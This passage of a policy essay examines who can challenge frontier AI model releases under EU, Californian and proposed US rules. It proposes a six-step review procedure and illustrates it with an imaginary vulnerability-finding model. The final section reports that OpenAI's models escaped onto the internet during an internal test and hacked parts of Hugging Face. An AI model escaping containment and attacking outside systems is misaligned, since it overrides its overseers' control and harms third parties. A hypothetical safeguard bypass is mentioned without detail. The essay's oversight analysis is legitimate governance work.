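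Article 90 comes closer to an outside check. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. A simple majority of them can send the AI Office a formal alert if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The office can demand documents, test the model and request changes. An outsider could send the panel evidence, but Article 90 doesn't entitle her to an answer, and the panel can send an alert only about certain kinds of risk. A bank that a developer had left off its access list would probably need another way to challenge its exclusion.

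### California's law and three proposals in Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but this lets outsiders act only after something has gone wrong. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

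To vet advanced models, the federal government relies on a voluntary scheme that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Congress has three main proposals before it. The FRONTIER Act, which six House members introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Developers would also have to publish information about their models and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

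Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised version of that bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards, with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who receives the developer's reasons | What an affected outsider can do |
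|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Act in force, code voluntary | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | Complain, if it has built a system on the model; otherwise send evidence and hope |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The public, through frameworks and release reports | Report a critical safety incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Independent assessors and a regulator, with some information for the public | Try to persuade officials |
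| MONITOR Act | Proposal | A regulator, which must approve the release | Try to persuade the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal | Government evaluators inside the company | Seek compensation for a model's unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act would do most for people a model has already harmed, because it would make developers liable to third parties. But if criminals used a model to attack a hospital and it did exactly what they asked, a patient might struggle to show that its actions were unintended. The MONITOR Act would instead have a regulator decide whether to approve each release before anyone can get hurt, and Congress could attach a right to object to that decision.

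### Standing when nearly everyone is affected

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which brings milder weather to some places and worse storms to others. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, use the story to ask who else should have had a say. Under this principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea is attractive for frontier models too, because a handful of companies make decisions that affect people everywhere.

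The usual objection is that the principle includes far too many people. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but saw that it might give Latin Americans a vote in American elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts such conclusions. He would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. For AI, this would mean a world parliament voting on each new model, in which a person with almost nothing at stake would have the same say as a patient on a ventilator.

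One solution is to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. But large numbers can still swamp a serious complaint. Suppose a release would save 100 million people €1 each and cost 1,000 people €50,000 each:

100,000,000 × €1 = €100 million

1,000 × €50,000 = €50 million

The hundred million people with a euro at stake would hold two-thirds of the influence. A threshold works better. If only people who stood to lose at least €1,000 could demand a review, only the thousand with larger stakes would get one.

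People can also influence a decision without voting on it. Fung and Gray include the right to speak at a hearing and a duty on decision-makers to examine how a decision affects people's interests. For a model release, everyone could receive the published reasons and send in evidence, while a smaller group could force the developer to answer. There are several candidates for that smaller group.

Representative bodies, such as patients' groups, unions and associations of small banks, can pay for experts and notice patterns that no individual would see. But choosing them is difficult, because a company that selects its own critics will probably favour polite ones. Cohen and Suzor think that formal opportunities to challenge should not depend only on invitations, and that objective criteria for standing could keep out people acting in bad faith.

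Randomly chosen citizens have no organisation to please, and they seem well suited to judging how much risk the public should accept. They are less good at speaking for people who aren't on the panel. If one person in a thousand depends on a particular medical device, a panel of 100 has less than a one in ten chance of including anyone who does.

States have lawyers, intelligence services and some bargaining power. For the call-centre worker in Manila, the Philippine government may be the only body that could get a developer's attention. But a government may want to use the model for its own spies or protect a national competitor, and some governments don't represent their people at all.

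The people who face the gravest loss have the strongest claim under Scanlon's test, though they may be too ill to make it or may not know they are at risk. States, organisations that meet published criteria, and any person or firm that can show a specific and serious loss should all be able to trigger a review. A panel of citizens could advise on how much risk is acceptable. The reviewer should also pay someone to look for people who have a lot to lose and haven't objected.

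### What makes a right to challenge usable

Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for public contestation. People must be able to organise, power must be divided, and the public must have information from sources besides the company.

Organising matters because most complaint systems deal with one person at a time. Cohen and Suzor point to Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money back from welfare recipients. People exposed it through complaints, social media campaigns, press reports, class actions and official inquiries. No single route was enough, but each put pressure on the others. Cohen and Suzor also warn that giving more people standing to sue achieves little unless the law limits what companies may do, because a court needs a rule to apply. A law on frontier models should therefore state what makes a release unacceptable as well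 as who may complain about it.

Dividing power means that someone besides the people who want to launch a model should be able to stop it. OpenAI tried a version of this. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned after staff and investors objected, and most of the board left. Cohen and Suzor note that the board had failed to give clear and persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. A reviewer with the power to block a release should also have to justify its decisions.

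A reviewer also needs protection from the companies it checks. Google shut down its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, most members of a similar board resigned after the company failed to consult them about Taser-equipped drones for schools. Cohen and Suzor suggest that the law require such posts and that independent committees fill them. They also suggest barring auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

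Independent information could come from those auditors, from a public database of incidents, or from a right to request company documents in the public interest. People would also need help understanding it. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about thousands of AI bills and policies and cites the passages it relies on. When 24 people tried it on two unfamiliar bills, the changes they proposed were mostly about how the provisions would apply in practice, which is the kind of comment a regulator would want. But they rarely opened the citations to check the answers, so an association that relied on such a tool would still need someone to read the documents.

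### A procedure in six steps

Research on managing the risks of frontier models offers little guidance on how to hear objections. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys the field but leaves out consultation to keep the task manageable. The design below therefore borrows from the procedures that worked, or nearly worked, in the other cases.

1. The developer gives an outside reviewer its full risk report and publishes a summary. The summary states who will get the model, when and why, and what evidence would show that the release is a mistake.
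2. For two weeks, anyone can send evidence or objections. People and organisations with standing can demand a review.
3. The reviewer studies the confidential report, with security-cleared advocates to argue for the people who can't see it.
4. The developer answers each serious objection in writing.
5. Within 25 days of the filing, the reviewer allows the release, sets conditions, requires staged access, delays it or orders compensation, and publishes its reasons.
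6. Anyone with important new evidence can ask the reviewer to reopen the decision.

A developer would go through this process for a new frontier model, or for a change that undermined its earlier justification, but not for every small update. The reviewer would be a public body whose members serve fixed terms, and either side could appeal to a court on points of law. A levy set by law should fund the reviewer, so that no developer could cut its funding over an unwelcome decision.

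### An illustration: a model that finds software flaws

Everything in this example is imaginary. Suppose the EU has adopted the procedure, and a developer called Larkfield has a model, Tern, that is very good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Larkfield wants to give Tern to 60 organisations on 29 March 2027 and put it on general sale on 31 May.

On Monday 1 March, Larkfield files its report. In the public summary, it explains how it chose the 60 organisations, gives its safety test results, and states that the case for general sale would fail if anyone found a technique that got past Tern's safeguards more than 5 per cent of the time. The summary doesn't describe any unfixed flaws. Larkfield sends those details straight to the people who can fix the software, without having to wait for the review.

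By 15 March the reviewer has 40,000 messages, but only 14 issues to consider. 38,000 of the messages are copies of one letter against selling such a model at all, and the other 2,000 raise 13 more issues. Software can help sort the messages, provided that people check a sample of those it puts aside. The reviewer judges an objection by whether it identifies who would suffer, how, and what change would help. The number of copies makes no difference, so an objection from one dialysis patient could carry more weight than a petition with a million signatures.

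It chooses four issues to answer in full. The mass letter is one of them, since a procedure that allowed only objections to the details would repeat Allegheny County's mistake with its screening tool. An association of 200 savings banks, including Inês's, objects that nobody on the list of 60 will check its members' payment software. A group of 300 small hospitals fears that the makers of its equipment can't repair it before criminals can buy access to Tern. Finally, Quillon, a rival developer, demands a six-month delay.

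Quillon is working on a similar product, and a delay would help it catch up. The simplest protection is to make objectors disclose their commercial interests and who is paying them, and to ignore lost sales as a reason for delay. Rivals should still be allowed to object because they may be best able to find a problem. Researchers at Amazon, for example, found the technique that led to the export order against Anthropic. The reviewer reads Quillon's evidence and finds nothing to suggest that a six-month delay would make anyone safer.

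From 16 March, two security-cleared advocates study Larkfield's full report. British courts use a similar arrangement in some deportation cases that involve secret intelligence. A special advocate sees the evidence and argues on behalf of the person facing deportation, but normally can't discuss it with him afterwards, so she may have to guess what he would say. In *A and Others v United Kingdom*, a 2009 case about people detained as suspected terrorists, the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively.

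The hospitals therefore need the gist of the evidence. The advocates learn from the confidential report that Larkfield expects Tern to find 9,000 serious flaws and assumes that developers will fix 150 a day. With the reviewer's permission, they tell the hospitals that the timetable depends on the speed of repairs, without revealing which products have flaws. The hospitals produce maintenance records which suggest that 80 a day is more realistic. If Tern finds all the flaws at the start, the difference over the 63 days between 29 March and 31 May is large:

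Larkfield's estimate: 63 × 150 = 9,450 repairs, enough for every flaw

the hospitals' estimate: 63 × 80 = 5,040 repairs, which leaves 3,960 flaws open

Larkfield answers in writing on 23 March. It accepts the lower figure but argues that a delay would keep a useful tool from thousands of honest security teams. The reviewer has to weigh this reasonable point against the danger to patients. The reviewer also asks a panel of randomly chosen citizens how much risk to hospitals they would accept for an earlier sale.

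On Friday 26 March the reviewer publishes its decision. The 60 organisations can start on Monday as planned. Larkfield must offer the savings banks a scan of their software by 19 April, without giving them the model itself, and must give reasons to any organisation it refuses. General sale is delayed by six weeks, to 12 July. By then, developers fixing 80 flaws a day will have had time to fix 8,400, leaving 600. Larkfield must also pay each hospital €10,000, a total of €3 million, because the hospitals must hire technicians at short notice.

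The reviewer rejects Quillon's demand and explains to the letter-writers why it hasn't banned the sale. They may still think the reviewer is wrong, but they can see which of its reasons to challenge, in court or in the next election.

### Delay and less careful competitors

The strongest argument against such a procedure is that it could lead to deaths by slowing down the people who defend computer systems. The review here takes 25 days, about a seventh of the six months within which Anthropic thought others might match Mythos. A developer can file while still preparing a launch, so much of that time need not be lost. If attackers already have a similar model, the reviewer should be able to let defenders start using the new one at once and hear objections afterwards. If the reviewer misses its deadline, the release should go ahead unless the reviewer has explained in writing why it needs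 a single extension.

The six-week delay to general sale is harder to defend if a less careful developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Suppose a company outside the EU puts such a model online on 14 June for anyone to download. The delay would then have allowed 1,120 repairs in two weeks, instead of 3,360 in six. Holding Tern back after that would do little to stop criminals, who could use the other model, but it would still inconvenience honest customers.

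The order should therefore let Larkfield ask for an earlier date if this happens, and the reviewer should answer within three days. The EU code already makes a similar allowance by exempting a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. But the earlier date shouldn't be automatic, because Tern might be easier for criminals to use than the other model, and a second dangerous model can add to the harm the first one does.

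A rule that applied to every developer in a large market would reduce the pressure to rush, though it couldn't remove it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and WLRN reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump dismissed the idea. The companies' support suggests that they might accept a delay that also bound their rivals, but it would be stronger evidence if such a rule were likely to pass soon.

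### Reopening the decision

On Monday 9 August, four weeks after Tern goes on general sale, a researcher shows the reviewer a technique that gets past its safeguards in 31 of 200 attempts:

31 ÷ 200 = 15.5%

This is three times the limit Larkfield set for itself in March. She only has to show that Larkfield has exceeded the limit, not that the limit was reasonable. The next day the reviewer orders Larkfield to switch off the part of Tern that writes working attacks, while leaving the rest available. The order lasts 14 days, and the reviewer must publish a reason for it without revealing the technique.

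Customers can object at a hearing on 17 August. A security firm reports that it can't test its clients' systems without the missing feature, so the reviewer lets firms that Larkfield has vetted use the feature again. Everyone else has to wait until Larkfield shows that a new filter works. During the export order of June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's customers had no hearing and didn't know how long the suspension would last.

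Reopening a decision helps less if the release can't be undone. Larkfield can switch off a feature because Tern runs on Larkfield's own computers. If it had put the model online for anyone to download, people would still be using copies whatever the reviewer ordered. The reviewer should therefore require much stronger evidence before allowing that kind of release, and should probably give people more time to object.

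Some harm also comes before any release. Buchanan reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its newest models had escaped onto the internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had no release to object to. The EU code covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its sale, and a challenge procedure could also cover the riskiest internal tests. A public window for objections would be impractical, since companies run many tests and have good reasons to keep them secret. But a reviewer and a security-cleared advocate could examine the plans before a company connected such a model to the internet.
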